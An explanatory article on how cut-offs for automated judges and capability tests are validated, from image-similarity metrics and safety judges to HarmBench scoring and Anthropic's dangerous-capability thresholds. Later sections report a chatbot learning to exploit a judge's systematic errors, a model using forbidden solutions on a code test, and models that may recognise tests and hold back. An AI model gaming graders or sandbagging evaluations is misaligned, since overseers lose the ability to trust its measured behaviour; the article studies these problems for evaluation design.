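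Hepburn and colleagues instead calculate how probable the actual votes are under each metric. If n of M people choose an answer and the metric implies a probability P of that choice, the probability of the votes is proportional to Pⁿ(1 − P)^(M−n). In the example, the votes are almost 90,000 times more probable under the first metric than under the second.

*CLPIPS* cites 2025 research in which existing metrics agreed only moderately with people's rankings of AI-generated images. By 2026, researchers were also questioning whether a single similarity score makes sense. Two photographs can share a colour scheme but show different animals, and people who disagree about whether they are similar may be attending to different things. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) introduces TPIPS, a metric that takes a written instruction saying which aspect to compare. "How dangerous is this answer?"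 is at least as vague as "How similar are these images?", so a safety judge's instructions should also say which kind of danger to score.

### Ranking, spacing and the boundary

A metric can agree with people in several ways, not all of which justify a cut-off. Suppose the developer compares three automated judges with the panel on four answers. The panel's scale is derived from its votes, and the 50% point on that scale is 60.

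| | Panel | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Answer 2 | 30 | 8 | 55 | 20 |
| Answer 3 | 50 | 62 | 75 | 35 |
| Answer 4 | 70 | 65 | 95 | 90 |
| Rank correlation with the panel | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Linear correlation with the panel | | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Matching verdicts with a cut-off of 60 | | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Judge 2 ranks and spaces the answers exactly as the panel does, but its scores are all 25 points too high. With a cut-off of 60, it fails answer 3, which most panellists accept. Neither correlation reveals the problem, because adding 25 to every score leaves both unchanged. Judge 3 ranks the answers badly, but its verdicts are all correct.

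The developer could rescue Judge 2 by moving its cut-off to 85, but would need the panel's votes to know that 85 is the right place. A good ranking makes a usable cut-off possible without saying where it is. Judge 1 also ranks the answers correctly, but its cut-off would have to fall between 62 and 65, where a scoring error of two points could reverse a verdict. Spacing therefore matters most close to the boundary. (Judge 3's perfect record could easily be luck, since four answers are far too few to trust it.)

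In *UniSlider*, Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) tested ranking and spacing on image edits. They were building a slider that changes a picture by equal visible amounts as the user drags it, so they needed a metric that gives twice the distance to a change that looks twice as big. Metrics like DreamSim are trained only on judgments about which image is closer, so their training doesn't guarantee this.

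The researchers made 15 scenes, each with an edit such as "make it winter" at four strengths. Fifteen people saw the original with two edited versions and chose the one that had changed more, for a total of 538 choices. The researchers then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a scale:

P(A looks more changed than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The values s_A and s_B are the positions of the two edits. If 73% of people choose A, it sits one unit above B.

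DreamSim had a rank correlation of 0.855 with this scale and a linear correlation of 0.862. TPIPS did about as well. Pixel error had a linear correlation of 0.740, and a comparison of colours alone had one of 0.513. The rank and linear correlations were within 0.01 of each other for every metric, so the researchers concluded that metrics that order edits correctly also space them almost evenly.

That conclusion may be too generous, because a linear correlation is a lenient test when each scene has only four edit strengths. If people placed the four edits at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a metric placed them at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would still be 0.96. The paper also describes an edit that was supposed to inflate a ball. DreamSim's scores showed steady progress early on because a white patch on the ball had turned red, though a person would have seen that the ball was still flat.

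In each of the 538 choices, a person said which of two edits had changed the picture more. These choices can't show where to set a cut-off, because both edits in a pair could have been barely visible or far too strong. To set one, the researchers would have had to ask a different question, such as whether an edit was visible at all.

### From a detection rate to a cut-off

Engineers call image compression "visually lossless" if people can't reliably tell the compressed image from the original. To turn this into a pass rule, they must choose a detection rate and find the corresponding score. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) worked out a way to do this for any metric and tested whether the resulting cut-offs matched human vision.

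The researchers began with a public collection of distorted images that people had already rated, and rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1. Five observers then tried to pick out the distorted image when it appeared beside the original. Each observer saw 20 levels of distortion 15 times, which gave 1,500 forced choices. A fitted psychometric function reached 75% correct at a distortion of 0.44, with an uncertainty of 0.05.

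To carry this threshold over to a metric, the researchers fitted a curve relating the metric's distance, d, to the rating scale, D:

D = a × d^b

The constants a and b differ between metrics. Setting D to 0.44 and solving for d gives (0.44/a)^(1/b), the distance below which two images should count as indistinguishable under a given metric.

The researchers then measured people's thresholds for noticing when pictures were rotated, shifted, enlarged or recoloured, and compared them with the changes at which six metrics crossed their new cut-offs. People needed a rotation of about 3.6 degrees to notice a difference reliably. On one large set of photographs, LPIPS crossed its cut-off at 0.15 degrees, so a developer who used that cut-off would reject photographs for rotations about 24 times smaller than people reliably notice. On small images of handwritten digits, LPIPS crossed its cut-off at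 3.7 degrees, very close to people's threshold. No metric matched people on every kind of change.

Five observers are a small sample, and the fitted curve adds its own errors. Still, the result suggests that a cut-off set for one kind of flaw may not suit another. The rated collection contained general image distortions, whereas a rotation moves almost every pixel but leaves the content intact. Similarly, a safety judge's cut-off fitted to dosing errors could be far too strict or too lenient for missing warnings.

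### Two ways of choosing a cut-off

Researchers have set thresholds for recent image benchmarks in very different ways. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can depict worlds with altered laws of nature. A generator first had to draw the ordinary version of a scene. If an automated judge scored that picture below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the generator got no credit for the altered versions.

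To choose the cut-off, the researchers sampled 150 pictures, mostly with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and people labelled whether the main subjects were recognizable. The agreement between the judge and these labels was:

| Cut-off | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74.0% |
| 0.4 | 82.7% |
| 0.5 | 94.0% |
| 0.6 | 86.0% |
| 0.7 | 78.0% |

Sampling mostly borderline pictures was a good decision, because a picture that scores 0.05 or 0.95 gets the same verdict at all five cut-offs. The result is evidence that the score agrees with human judgments near the boundary, though for a narrow question. With 141 of 150 verdicts correct, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 89% to 97%. The researchers did not try cut-offs of 0.45 or 0.55, and when describing the calibration they do not mention testing the chosen value on separate pictures.

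Lei and colleagues call 0.5 the "empirically optimal boundary for human cognitive recognition", but it is a boundary on one judge's scale, and another judge may give higher or lower scores. The benchmark's two judges are built on Gemini and Qwen models. For ordinary scenes generated by Janus-Pro-7B, the average score was 0.80 from Qwen and 0.69 from Gemini, so a cut-off of 0.5 is probably stricter when Gemini is the judge.

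In *TECCI*, Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) chose a cut-off by looking at examples. Their benchmark asks AI image editors to carry out difficult instructions. Five people rated each edited image from 1 to 5 on whether it followed the instruction, left the rest of the picture alone and looked natural. An edit succeeded only if its average rating was at least 4.5 on each criterion. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the five ratings for each criterion must total at least 23 out of 25, which requires at least three 5s.

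The researchers chose a cut-off of 4.5 after inspecting samples from every editor. They wanted a high standard that still separated the editors. Almost everything passed with a cut-off below 3, and very little passed at 5. These are sensible reasons for a leaderboard cut-off, and the editors' ranking changed only modestly between 3 and 4.5. But the inspection did not measure where users stop being satisfied. The paper's finding that no editor succeeded more than about 22% of the time depends heavily on the cut-off the researchers chose.

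Even the ranking of image editors can depend on whether they are judged by a success rule or by people's preferences. GPT Image 1.5 had an overall success rate of 5.7%, compared with 16.7% for Seedream 5.0 Lite. But when people chose directly between two editors' results, GPT Image 1.5 came out ahead of Seedream on the hand-written instructions and about level with it on the rest. GPT Image 1.5 often changed parts of the picture it should have left alone, and this counted against it more under the success rule than in people's choices.

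Agrawal and colleagues also built an automated rater to cover the whole benchmark. Its scores ran higher than people's, so they rescaled them to have the same average and spread:

new score = μ_H + σ_H × (old score − μ_A) / σ_A

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, H denotes the human ratings, and A denotes the automated ones. Rescaling gives the two sets of ratings the same mean and standard deviation, but it doesn't ensure that the same images, or even the same number of images, score above 4.5. For one editor, Nano Banana 2, the rescaled rater passed 65.9% of the full benchmark on instruction-following, while people passed 45.6% of their sample. On all three criteria together, the figures were 19.5% and 19.7%, so a close match overall can hide large errors on individual criteria.

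The paper reports that the rater matched the human overall result with 74.7% accuracy. People passed only about 17% of the edits across the five editors. If this accuracy refers to pass-fail verdicts, a rater that failed every image would have done better, at about 83%. A developer should always compare a rater's accuracy with that of one that gives everything the same verdict.

### One safety score, several abilities

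An automated safety score can fail at an earlier stage if its items don't measure the same thing. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford, reduces several safety tests to one number. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether the leaderboard's tests of refusing harmful requests measure a single tendency to refuse.

Three of the four relevant tests were of little use for comparing current models because their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%, so the researchers analysed the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. Two AI judges had graded each response, which passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

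If one tendency explained the results, a statistical model that gives each AI model a single refusal ability should predict which items that AI model passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted such models to 80% of the responses and predicted the remaining 20%. The best single-ability model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text raised this to about 77%, and it predicted better in all five repetitions of the test.

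The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training, which has little to do with recognizing danger. Even without these items, direct and embedded requests worked slightly better as separate scales than as a measure of a single ability.

A cut-off on the combined score can therefore treat very different models alike. HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 embedded ones and 100 copyright items in this analysis. Consider two invented models:

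| | Model X passes | Model Y passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (199) | 179 | 139 |
| Embedded requests (99) | 89 | 69 |
| Copyright items (100) | 40 | 100 |
| Total (398) | 308 | 308 |

X and Y both score 77.4%, so no cut-off on the total score can separate them, even though Y fails on 90 of the harmful requests outside copyright and X fails on only 30. A developer who cares about those requests needs a separate score and cut-off for each kind of request.

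The combined score also affected comparisons between companies. After matching OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, the researchers found 13 items on which the two companies' models still differed. When they matched the models separately within each kind of request, only one remained. The combined score may have created most of the differences, but the separate ability estimates may also have hidden real ones. The groups had only 21 and 11 models, and models from the same company are not independent. All the results depend on the two AI judges, whose verdicts the researchers did not check against human judgments.

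### Judges of mental-health conversations

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, compared three AI judges with a psychologist. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 and Google's gemini-2.5-flash used the same instructions to grade 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The psychologist rated a sample, of which 173 messages had complete scores from all three judges.

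The judges differed most on crisis handling, where a mistake would matter. Claude marked 30.8% of the relevant messages as failures, whereas Gemini marked 9.7%. Gemini's crisis scores were on average 1.89 points more lenient than the psychologist's on a scale from 0 to 5. Gemini also scored messages written by Google's model about a point higher than the other two judges did, while the GPT and Claude judges were slightly harsh on messages written by their own companies' models.

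Averaging scores from several judges is a common remedy for an unreliable judge. It works when the judges' errors are independent, but works badly when one judge consistently overlooks failures. For example, if two judges give a message 2 and a third gives it 5, the average is 3. Under a rule that fails anything below 3, the message passes even though two of the three judges would have failed it. Using the median score, which is 2, would avoid this.

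The judges agreed much better on the yes-or-no question of whether the conversation showed a crisis that called for a human to step in. Keeman and Keeman then corrected the frontier judges' scores towards the psychologist's ratings and trained a smaller open model to imitate the corrected scores. The smaller model's agreement with the corrected labels on crisis detection rose from 0.65 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It caught 92% of crises and its errors tended to be false alarms, but it became slightly worse at judging advice and boundaries.

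These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The corrected labels are machine scores adjusted with the help of one psychologist, who helped design the test and works at the laboratory that makes the judge. A judge that reproduces these labels therefore matches, at best, that psychologist's view. Earlier research found that psychiatrists differ widely on similar material, so a second psychologist might have corrected the labels differently. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge this and are running a study with several raters.

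### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers often set a minimum for a reliability coefficient, such as the 0.40 used in the study of three psychiatrists. A single minimum is a poor test of a judge that uses a cut-off, partly because different coefficients can give conflicting results. On consistency of tone, the three judges in Keeman and Keeman's study scored 0.81 on one measure of agreement and 0.28 on another. Nearly every message got a 4 or a 5, so the judges' scores were rarely far apart, but the judges barely agreed on which messages were better.

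The mix of cases matters too. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Keeman and Keeman used for crisis detection, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge correctly classifies 90% of crises and 90% of ordinary conversations. If half of the test cases are crises, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.80. If only 5% are crises, chance agreement rises to 82% and κ falls to 0.43. With a minimum κ of 0.60, the judge would pass on the first test and fail on the second, although its error rates are the same on both.

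A more meaningful minimum for the judge is the level at which human raters agree with one another. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, the automated rater agreed with people on visual quality slightly better than people agreed with one another (0.61 versus 0.56). In Lei and colleagues' study, two people agreed at 0.85, while the judges agreed with them at only 0.71 and 0.76, so there was room for a better judge. Matching human agreement is not enough if people agree poorly with one another.

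For a release decision, the developer should report two error rates at the chosen cut-off: the share of the answers the panel rejected that the judge passes, and the share of the answers the panel accepted that the judge fails. Whether the judge is good enough then depends on the consequences of those errors. A judge that catches 92% of crises misses 80 of every 1,000, which may be acceptable only if another safeguard follows.

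### A validation procedure

A developer who wants to use an automated judge for pass-fail verdicts could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a failure, and give the judge and the panel the same definition. Treat dosing errors, missing warnings and other kinds of failure separately.
2. Collect answers from several versions of the chatbot, with extra answers near the likely cut-off. Have people label them without seeing the judge's scores.
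3. Divide the answers into a calibration set and a test set. Keep all the answers to one question in the same set, since otherwise the test will contain near-copies of the calibration answers.
4. Choose the cut-off on the calibration set, using the costs of the two errors, and then freeze it along with the judge's model and instructions.
5. Run the judge once on the test set and report both error rates, with intervals, for each kind of failure.

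A developer who adjusts the cut-off after seeing the test results needs new test answers.

The test set also has to contain enough failures. As with the earlier limit on false alarms, the judge has to catch 59 out of 59 rejected answers for the developer to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of such answers. If the judge misses one, the test set needs 93 rejected answers, and if the judge misses three, it needs 153. A set of a thousand mostly harmless answers could contain far fewer rejected ones than this.

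Borderline answers make a judge look worse than it would in ordinary use, so the developer should weight the results. Suppose a test set of 500 answers gives these results:

| Danger score | Test answers | Judge agrees with panel | Share of version A's answers | Share of version B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 100 | 99% | 64% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 100 | 95% | 21% | 22% |
| 50–69 | 200 | 75% | 11% | 2% |
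| 70–100 | 100 | 97% | 4% | 6% |

The judge agrees with the panel on 88% of the test set. When results are weighted by how often each score occurs, agreement is 95% for version A and 98% for version B. The weighted figures are better estimates of everyday agreement, but the 75% agreement in the borderline band is more informative about the cut-off, so the developer should report both.

A change to any of the models can make the validation out of date. If the supplier updates the judge, the developer can run the new judge on the old answers and reuse the human labels. If the chatbot changes, its answers change too, and people have to label a new sample. A judge's agreement with people can depend heavily on which model produced the material. In Lei and colleagues' results, the Gemini judge agreed with people at 0.84 on images from Google's Nano Banana Pro but at only 0.58 on images from FLUX.2-dev.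 A developer who had tested the judge only on Google's images would have greatly overestimated its agreement with people on the FLUX.2-dev images.

### When a system learns to satisfy the judge

A judge can pass all these checks and still fail once a developer uses it to improve the chatbot. Validation measures the judge's error rate on answers that were not selected by score. Training or selection then favours answers with good scores, which can include unsafe answers that the judge wrongly scored as safe.

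The effect appears even when the judge's errors are random. Suppose the chatbot's possible answers to a difficult question have a true danger that averages 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's errors also have a standard deviation of 10. The developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the lowest score. On average, that answer will score about 45 but have a true danger of about 62, so it comfortably passes a cut-off of 60 that it should narrowly fail. Half of the apparent improvement is real, and the rest comes from picking an answer that the judge scored too low.

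Real judges also make systematic errors, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. If a judge gives lower danger scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor, training may teach the chatbot to add that recommendation to every answer, including those that give wrong doses. The scores would then improve even though the doses were still wrong.

Ghazanfari and colleagues measured an extreme version of this problem in image metrics. They used an optimisation program to make tiny changes to the original image in each 2AFC trial, aiming to make a metric pick the wrong alternative. People would see the changed image as the same picture. The researchers also built LipSim, a metric designed to resist such changes:

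| Size of the change | DreamSim agrees with people | LipSim agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

At the larger sizes, the program made DreamSim choose the wrong image almost every time. DreamSim's 96% figure held for the images its creators had collected, but not for images that a program had designed to mislead it. In another test, small changes raised DreamSim's average distance between an image and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6, a distance it normally gives to clearly different pictures.

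LipSim resists these attacks because its design limits how fast its output can change. If someone alters an image by ε, the distance LipSim measures from it to any other image can change by at most ε. This protection lowers agreement with human judgments on ordinary images by about ten percentage points. For changes up to about 0.42, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer on only 23% of trials, although LipSim was still correct on 83% under the attack they tried at 0.5. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, so the method doesn't transfer directly to a judge of written answers.

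Milder optimisation can also improve a metric's score without much improving what the metric is supposed to measure. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues repositioned the steps of an existing image slider, SliderEdit, to make them more even as measured by DreamSim. Unevenness fell by 27% on DreamSim but by only 1% on TPIPS, which was not used in the repositioning. For the researchers' own slider, the same procedure reduced unevenness by 25% on DreamSim and 9% on TPIPS. When 25 people compared the sliders, they judged the researchers' own the most even by a wide margin.

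The health-advice developer can copy this arrangement by keeping a second judge out of training and selection, and comparing its scores with those of the training judge. If the training judge's scores improve a lot and the second judge's don't, the chatbot has probably learned the training judge's mistakes. The second judge should come from a different family of models, because related judges may make the same mistakes. The developer should also have people label a fresh sample after each round of training, drawn mainly from answers that just passed, since undetected failures are most likely there.

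## How developers set dangerous-capability cut-offs

Nobody can directly check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so developers rely on indirect tests. The largest companies first describe a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. They then test each new model and judge how close it is to that threshold.

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 on dangerous-capability thresholds. In a post on the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) describes them as if-then commitments that require the company to add certain safeguards if a model has a certain ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's highest level is "Critical", which GPT-6 Astra met for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets lower "alert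 thresholds" on its tests to give warning before a model reaches one. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the capability level.

A capability threshold is a description with no percentage attached, so it is not a threshold in the psychophysical sense. Two of Anthropic's thresholds in early 2026 were AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model has reached such a threshold, a developer has to choose tests and then set a cut-off for each one.

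Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, contains cut-offs and scores for more than a dozen tests. The useful questions about each cut-off are where the number came from, whether anyone measured a curve around it, how often it gives the wrong result, whether it stayed the same from one model to the next, and who made the judgments.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

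Anthropic sorts most of its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. If a model scores below the cut-off on a rule-out test, the company treats the capability as absent. Scoring above the cut-off on a rule-in test counts as evidence that the model has the capability, so these tests usually require harder tasks or more consistent success. A model that scores above the cut-off on a rule-out test may still lack the capability, but that test can't rule it out.

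An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. Models with the capability would score above the rule-out cut-off 95% of the time, and models without it 60% of the time. For the rule-in cut-off, the figures are 40% and 2%. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that the model has the capability:

| | Score below the cut-off | Score above the cut-off |
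|---|---|---|
| Rule-out test | 5% | 40% |
| Rule-in test | 21% | 90% |

A low score on the rule-out test is reassuring, but a high one only raises the developer's estimate of the probability that the model has the capability from 30% to 40%. A high score on the rule-in test is strong evidence of the capability, while a low one is weak evidence against it.

Some tests have both a rule-out and a rule-in cut-off. Anthropic used two sets of long virology tasks to judge whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons. A score below 50% rules this out, a score above 80% counts as a rule-in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the first set and 90% on the second. The older Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had scored 84.5% and 89% on the first set, so only the newest model fell between the cut-offs on that set. Falling just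 short of 80% made no difference to the safeguards for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic was already applying the ones that go with this capability.

These scores are the best of five attempts, so they depend partly on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model's attempts average 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The best of five will average about 79% and the best of ten about 82%, so running the model more often would move it from the middle zone to a rule-in. Anthropic also reports the highest score from any version of the model it tested during training. That is cautious for a rule-out test, because it makes a falsely low score less likely. But a cut-off for a best score is only comparable between models if each gets the same number of attempts.

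### Where the numbers came from

The cut-offs for Opus 4.6 rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4.6's result | Basis for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 50% and 80% | 79% and 90% | None stated |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | 48.3% | Average score of experts |
| Creative biology questions | None | 60.3% | Not applicable |
| Virology uplift trial | 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 | Further analysis and expert advice |
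| Speeding up computer code | 100 times faster | 190 or 427 times | Estimated hours of expert work |
| Small research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 | Staff judgment, deliberately conservative |
| Hard coding problems | 22.5 out of 45 | 21.24 | Half of the problems |

An expert average is easy to explain and for others to check. But the 22.1% measures how well experts answer a set of questions, and the score at which a model becomes dangerous could be higher or lower. A model that scored 15% might still help a beginner a lot, while one that scored 48% might know more virology than most specialists and still be little use to someone without practical laboratory skills. Anthropic says it is unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, so it cannot tell from the score alone which case is closer to the truth.

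Anthropic wrote that it was unclear where to set a passing score for the creative biology questions. It expected a model that did badly on them to be unable to help with creative weapons work, but did not know what a good score implied. People with biology doctorates averaged 14% on some of the questions in a preliminary study, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.8%, Opus 4.5 52.4% and Opus 4.6 60.3%. If Anthropic had used 14% as the bar, as it did with the experts' 22.1%, all three models would have been far above it.

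This was the more careful decision, because an expert average does not mark where danger begins in either test. It also meant that the creative biology test could not contribute much to a verdict. Anthropic used the test as a weak sign of whether models were improving, and warned that gradual changes can make it hard to tell when a model crosses an important threshold.

Outside partners helped Anthropic choose a lower and an upper bound for each of six computational biology tasks. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to exceed all six lower bounds. As with pass marks set by an examination panel, a reader would need to know how many specialists set the bounds, what borderline case they had in mind, and how much they disagreed. The system card does not give these details.

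### Single points instead of curves

Most of these cut-offs are single points, with no measurement of how the risk changes on either side. The code-speeding task comes closest to having a curve. Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would need for each level of improvement:

| Speed-up | Estimated expert time |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 hour |
| 200 times | 8 hours |
| 300 times | 40 hours |

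A developer can use a scale like this to see how moving the cut-off would change the expert time it corresponds to. Raising the cut-off from a speed-up of 200 to 300, a 50% increase, would multiply the expert time by five. The official cut-off of 100 corresponds to between one and eight hours of expert time.

Opus 4.6's position on the scale depended on the software the testers ran it with. With Anthropic's standard set-up, its best result was 190 times, or just under eight hours of expert work. With an experimental set-up, it reached 427 times, well past the 40-hour mark. A capability cut-off therefore needs to specify the tools as well as the score, just as a refusal threshold describes a model together with its system prompt.

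### A limit that moved from 4.5 to 1.8

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with access to a model. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote a detailed plan for a difficult virology task, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 failures, or 25%, would be an important sign of growing capability, but it had lowered this cut-off to 1.8, or 10%, by the time it published the results for Opus 4.6. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures.

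The new limit is more permissive, because a model must now help people avoid many more failures before it reaches the cut-off. Anthropic says that, after more analysis and consultation with experts, it thinks 1.8 better represents the difficulties people would face in moving from a plan to physical work.

Rough arithmetic supports this explanation. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, a group at the old limit, averaging 4.5 failures, would produce a plan with no critical failures 0.6% of the time (0.75¹⁸). A group at the new limit, averaging 1.8, would do so 15% of the time (0.90¹⁸). If a single critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, people at the old limit would almost never succeed. Real failures probably occur together, which would make plans with no critical failures more common at both limits.

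The same arithmetic can also support the old limit. A rule-out cut-off is meant to be low enough that a model below it clearly lacks the capability. Under the new limit, Anthropic could rule out the capability even if nearly one plan in seven had no critical failures. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attempt would cause, so expert advice about laboratory difficulties could not settle the question.

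The change did not affect the verdict on any of the three models with published results, since all of them were above both limits. But the results are hard to compare:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Failures fell steadily as participants had more time. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra time may account for some of the differences. If it accounts for all of them, a fourth trial that gave participants a week could approach the cut-off without any improvement in the model. Each trial also had a control group that worked under the same time limit without the model, so Anthropic could have set the cut-off on the difference between the two groups, which would measure uplift. The assisted group's average alone also reflects the participants' expertise and the time they had.

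A developer may have good reasons to revise a cut-off, especially after early trials expose a flaw. It should then publish the pass-fail results under both the old and new cut-offs for at least one model. Anthropic published both cut-offs, so readers can work out these results themselves.

### Error rates without known cases

Ana's hit rate was easy to calculate because pharmacists had planted errors in half of the answers. Developers have no set of models known to be able to help a state weapons programme, so they can't count how many such models a test would miss.

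For the research thresholds, people could take the place of the missing models. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of small research projects based on its own past work, and treated a score below 0.6 as ruling out AI R&D-4. Opus 4.5 had scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, both just above the cut-off, so the test could no longer rule out the threshold. Anthropic could give the same projects to its entry-level researchers. If nearly all of them scored above 0.6, a model that scored below it would probably be less capable than they are. If a third of them scored below 0.6, the cut-off would be too high to rule anything out.

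Scores can also be too high if a model uses forbidden solutions, as Anthropic found Opus 4.6 had done consistently in two parts of a test of speeding up code. If a model recognises a test and holds back, its score can be too low. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the forum user cheema (2026), discusses the company's attempt to detect such recognition from the internal activity of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. An automated judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher meaning that awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice. In a set of behavioural tests, 43% of the transcripts reached that cut-off, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These were not tests of dangerous capabilities, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed what the model did.

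### 21.24 problems out of 45

Anthropic used 45 difficult coding problems to test for a lower research threshold, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The cut-off was half of the problems, or 22.5. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average and "remained below" the threshold. The gap was 1.26 problems, and Anthropic gives no margin of error.

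The size of the error depends on what the test is for. If Anthropic cares only about these 45 problems, the only randomness is the variation between runs of the model. Anthropic's rule calls for ten runs, but an average of ten runs could not end in .24, so the figure probably comes from more runs. Anthropic's main result on the same benchmark averages 25. With 25 runs, the standard error is at most 0.67 problems, and the model was probably below the cut-off.

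But Anthropic wants to know about software tasks in general, and the 45 problems are only a sample of them. If the model always solves some problems and never solves others, the standard error is

√(45 × 0.472 × 0.528) ≈ 3.3 problems

Here 0.472 is the share of problems solved and 0.528 the share not solved. The error would be smaller if the model's result on most problems varied from run to run, so 3.3 is close to the maximum. With an error of that size, the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 28 problems. The model could be well below or well above the cut-off, and a different set of 45 problems could easily have reversed the verdict. Anthropic would need about 1,200 problems to distinguish a true rate of 47.2% from 50%.

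A few faulty problems could also change the result. Suppose three of the 45 were impossible to pass because of automatic grading errors. Half of the remaining 42 is 21, so the model would have crossed the threshold with the same number of solutions.

Other evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 was already past this threshold. METR's curve put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide interval, and its results on speeding up code corresponded to roughly eight hours of expert work or more than 40. Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to the lower threshold, so the near miss did not exempt the company from any safeguards. The sensible verdict would have been "too close to call". A developer could reach that verdict automatically by adding a middle zone of about 5.5 problems on either side of 22.5, which allows a 5% chance of error at each edge.

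### The staff survey

Most of the automated tests for AI R&D-4 were no longer useful because Opus 4.6 had passed their cut-offs. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 of its technical staff whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tools and software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

Of the 16 people who responded, eleven said the model was unlikely to become able to replace an entry-level researcher, three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, and afterward counted none of the 16 as believing that the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

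Anthropic asked the five respondents to clarify because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their main one. For example, some had estimated that the model added very little to their own productivity, or doubted that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. All five turned out either to have been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or to be more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic published the original answers and the explanation, and said it expected such surveys to become much more ambiguous.

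Misunderstandings of this kind are a good reason to discard an answer. But Anthropic describes contacting only the five people on one side, so the follow-up could lower the count and not raise it. If Anthropic had also contacted the other eleven, and two of them had misread the question or changed their minds, the final count would have been two. People may also find it harder to defend a surprising answer when a colleague asks about it, particularly if the answer could delay a product.

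In signal detection terms, the follow-up may have improved the respondents' sensitivity by correcting their misreadings. It may also have shifted their criterion by making them want more evidence before saying yes. The published numbers aren't enough to separate these effects, because the survey included no cases with known answers.

A fixed question would have helped prevent the misreadings. It could list the tasks an entry-level researcher does in a typical month, state how much supervision the researcher gets, and ask whether the model could do all of the tasks with no more supervision than that. Respondents could explain the question in their own words before answering it, so that Anthropic could correct mistakes without knowing how anyone would answer.

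Anthropic also had not chosen a cut-off for the count in advance, though it expected a model at the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of the company. If it had decided beforehand that four yes answers out of 16 would mean it could not rule out the capability, the original five would have exceeded that cut-off, and everyone could have seen that the verdict depended on the follow-up. With a cut-off of nine, the follow-up would have made no difference.

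The survey could also have included catch trials, by asking the same question about an older model that clearly can't do the job and about an unnamed junior colleague who clearly can.

Sixteen people is a small sample. Five out of 16 is 31%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 56%. Even a count of zero is compatible with a true share of up to 17% of staff. Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance, not only the heaviest users of its models. This made the group more representative but also brought in people with less experience of what the model could do.

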